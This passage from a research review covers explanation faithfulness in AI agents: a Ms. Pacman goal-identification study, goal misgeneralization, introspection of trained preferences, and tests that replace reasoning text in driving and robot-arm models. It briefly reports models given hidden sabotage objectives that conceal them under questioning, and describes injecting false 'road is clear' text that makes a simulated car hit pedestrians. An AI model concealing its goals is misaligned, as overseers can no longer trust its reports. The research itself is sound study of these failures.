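Only the video beat chance for all four goals. The forecast's average is above 25 per cent mainly because people recognised the agent whose goal was to die in 50.5 per cent of cases. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign alone. For the other three goals, they were right about 30 per cent of the time. The description of the next action did well only for the survival goal, perhaps because people tended to choose that answer anyway. With the highlighted image, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

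People were confident in more than half of their answers about the next action, but those answers were right barely more often than guesses. They also rated their understanding of these descriptions at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as for the videos (3.56), although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. A researcher who collected only the ratings would have concluded that the two explanations were about equally good.

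The video's success gives little support to explanations, because the video shows the agent's behaviour and leaves the viewer to work out the goal. It may have done best because a single action fits many goals. A step to the left could take Ms. Pacman towards a dot or away from a ghost, but several seconds of play make the difference clearer. The study is also limited because some participants found the explanations confusing, there were only four questions per kind, and the agents sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals.

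An explanation can do better if it connects an action to the rewards behind it. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra network for each source of reward, alongside the agent. For a source c, the network learns

U(c; s, a) = |r(c)| + γ max U(c; s′, a′)

where s is the situation, a is the action, r(c) is the reward from that source alone, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The absolute value makes each network measure how strongly its source affects a route, whether the source is good or bad. The program then compares the agent's route with one the user expected, and produces a sentence such as "going up feels safer" because the other route passes dangerous blue obstacles.

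In a simple grid world, 81 people each made two predictions about whether an agent would go up or down. Of those given these explanations, 85.7 per cent got both right, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw only the agent's correct choice. The explanations more or less told people which objects to avoid, so the task was easier than working out a goal from scratch. The explanations are also expressed in terms of rewards that the designers defined. If the agent has learned to pursue something else, they may still describe the designers' goal.

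### When the agent learns a different goal

An agent can learn an unintended goal even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a 3D world that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changed in every episode, but during training the agent could follow an expert partner that visited the spheres correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following, skilfully avoiding obstacles, even though its score sank further below zero and it could observe the negative rewards.

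If this agent could speak and a researcher asked for its goal, it might answer "to visit the spheres in the right order" or "to follow my partner". The second answer describes its behaviour better, but a test that uses the reward as its answer key would accept only the first. The Ms. Pacman study has this weakness because it always treats the training reward as the correct answer. CRAFTER-XAI-Bench largely avoids it by checking predictions against what the policy does.

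The mismatch can arise in very simple worlds. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no reward. During training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem, because they had experienced a world without monsters.

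More varied training does not always prevent the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly generated grid worlds still learned unintended goals. Methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, were more robust.

Researchers who train an agent to have a known goal need to measure the goal it has learned. Brown and Young (2026) describe a way to do this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in two-dimensional mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

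The choices were consistent enough to summarise as one score per object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in the remaining quarter 89.7 per cent of the time. The agents mostly generalised by shape rather than colour, so an agent trained to reach a red cross would tend to prefer a cross of another colour to a red object of another shape. Agents trained on a second target also kept some of their preference for the first. The latest reward would therefore be an incomplete standard for checking such an agent's explanations, and "I like crosses" might be more accurate than "I am looking for the red cross".

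### An agent that states its own goal

Tests of this kind should compare the goal the researchers intended, the goal the agent's choices reveal, and the goal it reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) makes this comparison with language models, which have no simulated body. It builds on *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which found that models trained to choose according to random preferences could describe those preferences accurately, and that further training improved their descriptions.

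Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The researchers randomly picked how much weight each character gave to each attribute, so the model could not guess the weights from common sense, and they never stated them in the training text. They then used the model's choices to estimate the weights it actually gave to the attributes and, in separate conversations, asked it to state them.

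After 1,000 training steps, the correlation was 0.82 between intended and actual weights, but only 0.25 between actual and reported weights. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its preferences. An agent can therefore pursue a planted goal well before it can describe that goal. Smaller models of the same family learned to make good choices but never learned to report them accurately.

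The researchers also looked for a common cause of the choices and the reports. They took 32 pairs of models that made similarly good choices, each pair with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same internal information as the choices.

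An agent may also be able to describe its goal but not do so. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave language models hidden objectives in sabotage tasks and then questioned them. Models that had learned to admit factual errors were more likely to confess their objectives, even under pressure to conceal them. An agent's wrong report of its goal could thus come from ignorance or concealment, and the report alone would not show which.

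Existing agents meet some of the requirements for a 3D version of these tests. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games with a keyboard and mouse, talks to the user and writes down its reasoning. Its developers trained it first on recorded play and then by reinforcement learning. But it normally receives its goal as an instruction, so it could answer a question about it by repeating the instruction. Researchers would have to instil the goal through the reward alone, keep it out of the text the agent receives, and train several copies with different goals.

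They would also need to consider where the agent's words come from. To teach SIMA 2 to combine reasoning with action, its developers had another model, Gemini Pro, add reasoning and dialogue to recordings of successful play. The added text had to fit the scene and the actions. This teaches an agent to produce plausible reasons for a player's movements, but not necessarily the reasons for its own. The developers then used reinforcement learning to reward SIMA 2 for completing tasks and correctly answering questions about the game, neither of which requires it to know its own goals.

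State editing would be harder than in Crafter. Commercial games generally don't give researchers access to the game's internal state, so SIMA 2's developers often had to judge success from text on the screen or ask people to watch recordings. Research simulators provide this access, but the agent sees only images and keeps a history of recent frames and its own earlier words. If a researcher removed iron from the latest frame, it would still appear in the earlier ones. The researcher would have to change the world and replay the episode, or edit the whole history consistently. The predictions would also have to be about events, such as which building the agent enters, because no explanation could reasonably predict the next mouse movement.

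A causal test of the stated goal is also difficult because the reset used in DaxDucks erases beliefs held in the memory state but not goals learned through reward, which are part of the network's weights. Researchers could train the agent to pursue whatever goal it reports, but the reward would then no longer give it one fixed goal against which to check the report.

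## Stated reasons and braking in a driving simulator

In DaxDucks, Roy and colleagues could inject a false report only after wiping the agent's memory, so the agent had no other knowledge to weigh against it. Driving models that write a reasoning trace before they act allow a harder test, because researchers can replace the trace and leave the camera images unchanged. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Uber in *VLADriveBench*, using three vision-language-action models in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. They also measured how well each model's text matched its driving when they left the text unchanged, and the two kinds of measurement gave opposite results.

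### How the three models turn text into movement

*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi. At each step, the model writes a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a decision with reasons. It then processes the images and this text to produce one final token, and a separate planning network converts that token's internal numbers into a path. The text can influence the path only through this token. But the token also draws on the images directly, so the model could plan well without using the text.

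Fu and colleagues trained ORION to reproduce annotated answers and recorded driving, and to avoid collisions and the edge of the road. Nothing in this training rewarded the model for making its text agree with its path.

The other two models, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, come from NVIDIA. Each writes a single sentence that gives a decision and its cause, such as stopping for a pedestrian in the lane. A second network, the action decoder, then refines random noise in several steps into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), every layer of this decoder has access to the internal numbers that the language model computed for the images, the car's recent motion and the sentence. Both the sentence and the images can therefore influence the path directly.

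The sentences in the training data explain other drivers' decisions, so the model learns to explain someone else's movements rather than its own, as in SIMA 2's training. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how labellers, mostly language models, looked for causes in the two seconds of video before a decision and used the following six seconds to identify the decision.

*Alpamayo-R1* also describes using reinforcement learning to make the model's words and movements agree. A program translates the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and works out from the model's sentence which manoeuvre it intended. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A small version of the model had a consistency score of 0.62 after imitation alone. Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning raised its grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered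 consistency to 0.53, making the stated reasons a worse guide to the driving. Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 and kept the grade at 4.5.

NVIDIA trained the released version of Alpamayo R1 by imitation only, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, which Nguyen and colleagues say was meant to improve the agreement between text and action. It also has a newer language model and, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), 3 million training sentences, compared with the 700,000 that NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025) lists for R1. The tests do not cover Alpamayo 2 Super, the larger successor that NVIDIA has since announced.

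### One object per scene, or none

Each test scene contains only one relevant object: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. The researchers therefore know what a good explanation should mention. The weather is clear and there is no other traffic. The pedestrian may stand in the lane, walk along it or cross it, and in some scenes has left it by the time the model's car arrives. The stopped car is either in the model's own lane or in the next one. There are 18 scenes, counting red and green lights separately, and each model drove each scene three times.

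These scenes are less suitable for measuring the text's effect. When a pedestrian is in view, the car may brake because of the image, and a sentence about the pedestrian has little further effect. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran their main interventions on two empty roads, a city street with its traffic light fixed on green and a quiet suburban road. Nothing visible on either road requires braking, so if the researchers insert a sentence about a pedestrian and the car brakes, the text is the only possible reason.

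### Four measures without interference

Nguyen and colleagues first recorded what the models wrote and did on their own. *Mentioning* is the share of steps at which the text names the relevant object, *hallucination* is the share at which it describes something that is not there, and *contradiction* is the share at which its claims conflict with each other. *Alignment* is how closely the speed change described in the text fits the one the model makes, so it is a form of correlational faithfulness.

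The researchers counted contradictions by hand. For the other measures, three language models labelled each text, and the researchers used the majority label. The models' labels agreed almost perfectly with those of a person who checked 200 samples.

Alignment is the hardest of the four to define, because the meaning of a phrase like "maintain speed" can depend on how fast the car is going. At 8 metres per second it means holding that speed, but in a car that has just set off it means getting up to normal speed. The program therefore gives the text and the action each a set of acceptable labels (accelerate, maintain, decelerate) and counts a step as aligned if the two sets overlap.

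Suppose the car is moving at 3 metres per second and the text is "maintain speed". The program labels this text "accelerate" because the car is moving below 5 metres per second. If the controller then sets a target of 3.1 metres per second, the change is under 10 per cent, so the action counts as either "maintain" or "accelerate". The step is aligned because "accelerate" matches the label. If the target is 2.9 metres per second, the action counts as either "maintain" or "decelerate", so the step is not aligned.

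The program averages over distance instead of time:

alignment = (1/B) · Σ (aligned steps in metre b / all steps in metre b), summed over the B metres driven

Otherwise, ten seconds of waiting at a red light would contribute 100 steps and two seconds of driving only 20.

The table gives the alignment of ORION and Alpamayo 1.5, in per cent, as the car approaches the object.

| Scene | ORION, 10–20 m away | Alpamayo 1.5, 10–20 m away | ORION, under 10 m | Alpamayo 1.5, under 10 m |
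|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 82 | 99 | 79 | 100 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94 | 56 | 92 | 47 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 92 | 13 | 90 | too few cases |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100 | 82 | 98 | 52 |
| Red light | 83 | 67 | 77 | 96 |
| Green light | 84 | 55 | 88 | 50 |
| Stop sign | 74 | 100 | 76 | 95 |

ORION scores higher in 8 of the 13 possible comparisons and never falls below 74 per cent. Alpamayo 1.5 scores higher with pedestrians in the lane, with stop signs and close to red lights, but its score is only 13 per cent when it approaches a stopped car.

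Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores to timing. The Alpamayo models start slowing early and are moving very slowly well before they reach the object, while slowing down is still the action given in their text. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, the action counted as "maintain" in all but one of 4,542 cases for the two Alpamayo models combined, regardless of the text. The measure may contribute to this. The Alpamayo models and ORION use different controllers, and a controller that changes speed gradually would often stay within the 10 per cent margin and count as maintaining speed.

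ORION's text described the scene much less accurately than the Alpamayo models' text did. When a pedestrian was in the lane, ORION described things that were not there at 50 to 72 per cent of steps, compared with 17 to 21 per cent for the Alpamayo models. Of 126 hand-checked ORION texts, 14.3 per cent contradicted themselves, while the rate for Alpamayo was below 0.2 per cent. Within 10 metres of a red light, ORION gave the right colour in only 54 per cent of the texts that mentioned the light. A model that relied on such text would probably drive badly, but ORION drives well by the usual standards, so its driving may depend on something other than the text.

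A low mentioning score is not always a fault. The Alpamayo models mentioned the stopped car in the next lane less often as they approached it, while ORION kept mentioning it. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the car 99 per cent of the time at a distance, but 72 per cent of the time between 10 and 20 metres. The car was not in the way, so leaving it out of an explanation was reasonable.

### Replacing the text

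For the causal tests, Nguyen and colleagues replace the reasoning trace just before the model plans its path. They replace all three of ORION's written answers. For Alpamayo, they replace the sentence and have the language model process the new words one at a time, so that the action decoder receives the same input as if the model had written them. The images, the car's recent motion and the random numbers stay the same.

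This procedure could disturb the model even if the new text meant the same as the old. As a control, the researchers convert the model's own text to ordinary words and reinsert it in the same way, so any change in the path would come from the procedure. The Alpamayo paths were identical with and without reinsertion, and ORION's differed by less than 2 millimetres three seconds ahead, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor. Larger changes in the main tests must therefore come from the words.

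Nguyen and colleagues used two kinds of test. In *open-loop* tests, the car continues on its normal course while the program compares the paths planned with the new text and the original at each step. In *closed-loop* tests, the car follows the new path, so a small change at one step affects what the cameras show at the next, and the effects can build up.

### ORION responds to the wrong features of its text

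The researchers first wrote texts that should make ORION brake. These described a pedestrian, an animal or a red light ahead and included an instruction to slow down and stop. In the open-loop tests, the planned path became longer instead of shorter. In the closed-loop tests on the city street, ORION's average speed rose from 6.45 to about 8.2 metres per second. With a text that included an instruction to accelerate, its average speed was slightly lower than normal, at 6.35 metres per second.

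Nguyen and colleagues then looked for a text that would slow the car down. They took one that ORION had written just as it braked and inserted it at every step of another run. This shortened the planned path at 82 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average at three seconds. The text describes a clear road and gives the decision as "maintain speed and follow the lane". The only possible reason to brake in the text is a stationary car 30 metres ahead, which ORION often reports when no car is there.

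To test whether the meaning mattered, the researchers shuffled the words at random. The shuffled text shortened the path by 0.43 metres, practically the same amount. Shuffling keeps words such as "car" and "stationary", which might have been enough to trigger braking. The researchers therefore replaced the whole text with repetitions of "depicts", a word that appears in every description ORION writes on this street. This shortened the path by 0.85 metres, which showed that braking did not require those words.

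They repeated these tests with nine random seeds. The table shows the average change in planned distance at three seconds, in metres. Negative values mean a shorter path.

| Text given to ORION | City street | Suburban road |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| Animal in the lane, stop | +0.21 | +0.12 |
| Red light, stop | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.17 | +0.12 |
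| ORION's own text from a braking step | −0.43 | −0.31 |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 | −0.24 |
| "Depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 | −1.14 |
| "Depicts", 3 times | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| "Depicts", 150 times | −3.72 | −5.32 |

The instructions to stop and to accelerate had almost the same effect. Text length mattered far more. Three repetitions of "depicts" made the path longer, while 150 made it several metres shorter. The relationship was not perfectly regular, since 50 repetitions had little effect on the city street. On the suburban road, shuffling the words removed about a quarter of the original text's effect, so word order may play some part there.

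When the researchers changed one part of the original text at a time, the general description of the scene often mattered more than the list of objects or the decision, though a reader looking for ORION's reasons would probably focus most on the decision.

With the re-routed decoder in DaxDucks, changing the report had almost no effect. ORION's text does affect its driving, sometimes strongly, but not in the way the text's meaning suggests. ORION would have scored well on a test that only measured whether a different text leads to a different path. The researchers also had to check whether the path changed in the right direction, and whether nonsense text worked as well as meaningful text.

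ORION's alignment is probably high because the images influence both its text and its path, just as agent A's memory of the kettle determined both its words and its movements.

### Alpamayo 1.5 follows the instruction

The texts for the Alpamayo models were single sentences like those the models generate. One was an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, and the others were to stop for a pedestrian or a stationary car blocking the lane. The table shows the change in planned distance at two seconds, again in metres and from open-loop tests.

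| Text given to the model | Alpamayo 1.5, city street | Alpamayo 1.5, suburban road | Alpamayo R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.08 | +0.23 | +0.05 |
| Pedestrian, stop | −0.35 | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| Stationary car, stop | −0.39 | −0.33 | −0.07 |

All the changes are in the right direction. They look small because in an open-loop test the car keeps its normal speed and each new plan starts from there. In the closed-loop test on the city street, Alpamayo 1.5 acted on the false text at every step, so the effect built up. With the sentence about a stationary car, the simulated car was 2.1 metres behind its normal run after 2 seconds, 10.2 metres after 4 seconds and 20.1 metres after 5.9 seconds. With the sentence about a pedestrian, it finished 14.9 metres behind. Reinserting the model's own text changed the result by only 0.6 metres, which could be due to chance.

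The sentence about accelerating had no clear effect in the closed-loop test on this street, perhaps because the car was already driving at a normal speed, but it made a large difference on the suburban road. There, Alpamayo 1.5 tended to stop and describe nonexistent speed bumps and animals, and it never reached the end of the road in four attempts. When the researchers replaced its text with the instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The model's false statements had evidently helped to keep it stationary.

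This is good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 follows the decision in its text, but weaker evidence that it follows the reason. Every braking sentence starts with "Stop" and the other sentence starts with "Accelerate", so the model might respond to the first word and ignore the pedestrian or the car. The sentences may work only as instructions, like the injected reports in DaxDucks. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the shuffled-word and single-word tests with Alpamayo. A sentence that combined "stop" with a clear road, or named a pedestrian without giving an instruction, would test whether the model uses the reason or only the instruction.

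Alpamayo R1's responses were much weaker, and it drove too erratically for a clean closed-loop test. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that only Alpamayo 1.5 received. This is plausible, and NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) also credits this training with improving alignment. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer language model and was trained on a larger set of sentences, which could also have contributed. Testing one model before and after reinforcement learning, with nothing else changed, would show whether that training caused the difference.

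It is also unclear why rewarding consistency would make the path depend on the text, since a sentence written to fit a path chosen from the images would earn the same reward. If the reward did strengthen the causal link, this may be because the action decoder already had access to the sentence, so following it was an easy way to be consistent.

### A false "road is clear" with an obstacle ahead

Mistakenly telling a car to brake on an empty road delays the car, but mistakenly telling it to accelerate towards an obstacle could be fatal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore placed obstacles on the simulated road and, at every step, gave Alpamayo 1.5 the text about a clear road and accelerating. They ran four trials for each of three obstacles. Without the false text, the car always stopped.

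| Obstacle | Collisions with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The researchers conclude that the influence of the text depends on how visible the obstacle is. The text can override the sight of a pedestrian near the kerb, who takes up little of the image, but it has no effect when a car fills the lane and dominates the image.

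The results for the two pedestrian positions differ by a single trial, which could easily be chance. The difference between pedestrians and the car is more convincing. Seven of the twelve trials ended in a collision, and if the type of obstacle made no difference, the chance that all four car trials would avoid one is about one in a hundred. But a car differs from a pedestrian in more than size, and the model may have learned to respond to the two differently. Varying the size, distance and contrast of one kind of obstacle would show whether visibility explains the difference, but Nguyen and colleagues leave this for later work.

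These collisions show a disadvantage of causal faithfulness. Because Alpamayo 1.5 acts on its text, an error in the text can become a driving error. ORION runs less of this risk because the meaning of its text has so little influence on its driving, but for the same reason its text is useless as an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking the text for hallucinations before it reaches the action decoder, or designing models in which the text has a real but limited influence on decisions that affect safety.

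The danger is probably smaller in normal use than in this test. The researchers forced the same false sentence on the model at every step, whereas a model writing its own text has a new chance to detect the obstacle at each step. Alpamayo 1.5's own text mentioned a pedestrian in the car's lane at about 76 per cent of steps when the pedestrian was further away and 86 per cent within 10 metres. Failing to mention a pedestrian is also less harmful than falsely stating that the road is clear.

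### Why the effects may be smaller on real roads

ORION learned from recordings made in CARLA, but the Alpamayo models learned from 80,000 hours of real driving. Licensing restrictions prevented Nguyen and colleagues from testing the Alpamayo models on similar footage. CARLA's computer-generated streets are unfamiliar to these models, so the images probably influence their driving less than usual and the text influences it more. The researchers therefore regard the measured effects on Alpamayo as upper bounds. With familiar images, Alpamayo 1.5 might fall less than 20.1 metres behind, and it might stop for the pedestrian near the kerb despite the false text.

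The unfamiliar images also make the comparison with ORION uneven, because ORION receives images of a familiar kind, which could weaken its response to the text. But this difference cannot explain why ORION plans a longer path when the text contains an instruction to stop, or why a single repeated word affects it more than its own sentences do.

Nguyen and colleagues expect the direction of the effects on Alpamayo to hold on real roads, because its action decoder has direct access to the text. But this design does not guarantee a strong effect, since Alpamayo R1 shares it and responds only weakly. Other tests of Alpamayo 1.5 also give reason to doubt that the effect is large, though their results differ on whether there is any effect. On real footage, Manalu and colleagues found that changing the content of the text moved the planned path at most a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did,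 while *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports no measurable influence of the text.

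## Rewriting a robot arm's reasoning on a simulated table

Nguyen and colleagues used empty roads so that nothing in the camera images would compete with the text they inserted. With a robot arm, the instruction can also compete with the text. A model told to "put the wine bottle on the rack" usually writes a reasoning trace about picking up the wine bottle, which mostly repeats information it already has. If researchers delete the trace and the arm still fetches the bottle, the instruction may have been enough. Two studies from 2026 tested the same model, DeepThinkVLA, on a simulated table. In one, the trace could redirect the arm, but in the other, correcting or deleting the trace made no detectable difference to the arm's success.

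### Only one suite leaves the goal to language

The tasks come from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for studying how robots learn one task after another. Each of its 130 tasks has a scene, a written instruction and a goal stated as a logical condition, such as On(wine bottle, rack). The arm succeeds if the condition holds in the simulator. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations by people who steered the arm by hand.

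Studies of vision-language-action models mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) examined the task files to see how much the tasks in each suite depend on the instruction.

| Suite | Scenes | What the arm can learn only from the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | Ten, with one task each | Which object to put in the basket |
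| LIBERO-Spatial | One, with the objects arranged differently for each task | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate |
| LIBERO-Goal | One, shared by all ten tasks | The entire goal |
| LIBERO-Long | Nine, of which eight have one task each | Very little |

Even the first two rows overstate the need for language. A model trained on LIBERO-Object could learn which object goes with which scene and ignore the instruction. This shortcut fails on LIBERO-Goal, where every task has the same stove, cabinet, bowl, plate, wine bottle and cream cheese in the same places. The task could be to turn on the stove, open a drawer or put the bowl on the plate, and the image doesn't show which. Without an instruction, a model would guess correctly about one time in ten.

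Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that models do take such shortcuts. They varied seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Modest changes to the camera or the starting position could cut success from 95 per cent to below 30. Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes, but not because the models were especially good at language. OpenVLA-OFT, which writes no reasoning, did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the instruction named a different target, models tended to go for the original object.

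They report that blank instructions significantly reduce performance only on LIBERO-Long. This is hard to reconcile with the structure of LIBERO-Goal, where a model without an instruction should fail most tasks. Perhaps small differences in how the tasks begin reveal the goal. DeepThinkVLA does depend on language on LIBERO-Goal, though, because a wrong instruction makes it fail almost nine times in ten.

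### A trace before every ten steps

DeepThinkVLA has 2.9 billion parameters and receives images from two cameras, one facing the table and one on the arm's wrist. It first writes a trace, typically a description of where the objects are and what the arm should do next. It then outputs ten steps of movement in a single pass. Each step consists of seven numbers: three for the position of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. According to the demonstration page for *DeepThinkVLA*, a full-sized step moves the hand about 5 centimetres. After ten steps, the model receives new images and writes a new trace. The model can draw on the trace when producing all 70 numbers, but it can also draw directly on the images and the instruction.

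DeepThinkVLA first learned by imitating demonstrations. A large vision-language model wrote reasoning for the frames where the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller model wrote it for the frames in between, for a total of 273,465 annotated frames. Like Alpamayo, DeepThinkVLA therefore learned to explain movements it had not produced.

Reinforcement learning in the simulator followed. The model earned its reward for completing the task, with a small extra amount for putting the trace in the right format and nothing for what the trace contained. It tried each task several times, and every token in attempt i, whether part of a word or a movement, received the same credit:

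A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R(i) is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. If six of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, every token in those six gets credit of +0.58, and every token in the two failures gets −1.73. A sentence that had no effect on the movement gets as much credit as one in the same attempt that guided it, so this reward does not guarantee the arm will follow its text.

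The developers' own tests give mixed evidence of a link. On the standard tasks, the fully trained model succeeds in 97.0 per cent of episodes with its trace and 96.5 per cent when meaningless placeholders replace it. Replacing the trace with random text reduces success to 85.1 per cent overall and 60.2 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. *DeepThinkVLA* suggests that the model uses a coherent trace when it has one and otherwise relies on what it has learned to do from the images. It is unclear whether the random text was tested on the model from before or after reinforcement learning, because one of the two results reported alongside it matches the earlier version and the other matches the later one.

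The developers also restricted the arm's joints, so it had to reach the same places by unfamiliar movements. Success fell by 32.0 percentage points before reinforcement learning and by 24.4 points after it. *DeepThinkVLA* treats this as evidence that reinforcement learning connected the trace to the movements. But with the joints restricted, removing the trace lowered success by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning (from 64.8 to 60.5 per cent) and by 3.8 points after it (from 72.6 to 68.8 per cent). Reinforcement learning made the model more robust, but there is no sign that it made the model rely more on its trace.

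Traces also seem to help during training. A version trained without them reached 93.8 per cent on the standard tasks, while the version trained with them reached 96.5 per cent even when researchers removed its trace. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to write traces rather than from having one when choosing a movement. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained to predict explanations benefited similarly.

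### A correct trace with a wrong instruction

Trinh and colleagues removed the redundancy between instruction and trace on LIBERO-Goal by introducing errors into one of them. A program replaces every object name in the text with another from a list of 29 names used somewhere in LIBERO and leaves the other words unchanged. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the milk".

When the instruction is wrong, the model also writes a wrong trace. The researchers pair a wrong instruction with a correct trace by replacing the model's text before it plans its movements. They pair a correct instruction with a wrong trace by swapping the names in the trace after the model writes it. Each of the four conditions covers 600 episodes, 60 per task. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

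| | Correct trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3 | 76.5 |
| Wrong instruction | 59.3 | 11.5 |

A wrong instruction reduces success from 97.3 to 11.5 per cent. Supplying the correct trace while leaving the instruction wrong raises it to 59.3 per cent, recovering more than half of the loss. The images, instruction and network are the same with and without the correct trace, so the trace must have caused the improvement.

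Having a wrong trace instead of the correct one lowers the score by about 20 points when the instruction is correct, and by 48 points when the instruction is wrong. A test that always leaves the instruction intact can therefore badly underestimate the trace's effect. Roy and colleagues had to wipe the agent's memory in DaxDucks for the same reason. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, though, because the wrong trace contradicts the correct instruction but agrees with the wrong one.

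Trinh and colleagues planned the fourth condition, which combines a wrong instruction with a correct trace, after they had results for the other three. Before running it, they wrote down their hypothesis, their statistical test and what each possible result would mean, so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

The test compares success on each of the ten tasks with and without the correct trace. It ranks the ten differences by size and adds up the ranks of the tasks that improved. If the trace had no effect, the sum would reach 45 or more 4.2 per cent of the time. All ten tasks improved, giving the maximum sum of 55, which would happen by chance once in 1,024 times. The gains ranged from 10 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack to 87 points for turning on the stove.

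The researchers hypothesised that the trace, not the instruction, determines which object the arm goes for. They therefore predicted that a correct trace would restore nearly all of the lost success, leaving a shortfall of 5 to 15 points. The actual shortfall was 38 points. They had decided in advance that a shortfall at least as large as the drop caused by a wrong trace would refute the hypothesis, so they reported it as refuted. They had also expected a wrong instruction with a correct trace to do less harm than the reverse. It did more, but ten tasks were too few for a meaningful test of that difference.

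Four repeats of the same 200 episodes, on two computers, gave identical outcomes, so chance variation between runs is not a concern. The 38 points may reflect the influence of the wrong instruction, or the model may do worse whenever two texts conflict. It is also unclear how much of the 48-point gain came from adding correct text and how much from removing wrong text. Running the wrong instruction with an empty trace would separate these two effects.

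The success rates also do not show what the arm does when it fails. Trinh and colleagues looked at recordings of five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove but the trace named something else. In three, the trace named an object that was not on the table (a basket, a moka pot and milk), and the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, it named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm went for it. One of those traces even said that the arm needed to turn a knob on the cream cheese. Five episodes of one task are weak evidence, but they suggest that naming the wrong object does the most harm when that object is on the table.

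### Correcting the trace while the arm works

If a trace can mislead the arm, correcting its text might help the arm. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system to make such corrections during an episode. They trained a separate network to estimate, from the camera images and the unfinished trace, the probability that the finished trace will be correct. For the robot arm, they trained it on about 47,000 traces that a vision-language model had checked against the images.

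When the estimated probability falls below a threshold, the system adjusts the model's choice of the next token. It considers the ten likeliest candidates and changes the probability p(w) of each candidate w to

p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp( β · (g(w) − ḡ) )

Here g(w) is the network's estimate of the log-odds that the trace will be correct if it continues with w, ḡ is the average of this estimate over the ten candidates, and β sets the strength of the correction. For the robot arm, β was 10, so if a candidate's estimated log-odds are 0.2 above average, the program multiplies its probability by e², or about 7.4, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The correction does not change DeepThinkVLA's weights.

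After correction, the traces' claims about whether the gripper was holding something were correct 90.2 per cent of the time, up from 69.3, and their claims about what to do next were correct 85.9 per cent of the time, up from 68.8. One uncorrected trace described the arm as holding a moka pot and about to put it on the stove, although the gripper was empty. The corrected trace described the gripper as above the pot and about to grasp it. The accuracy of claims about the location and identity of objects hardly changed. The model already identified objects correctly 94.4 per cent of the time.

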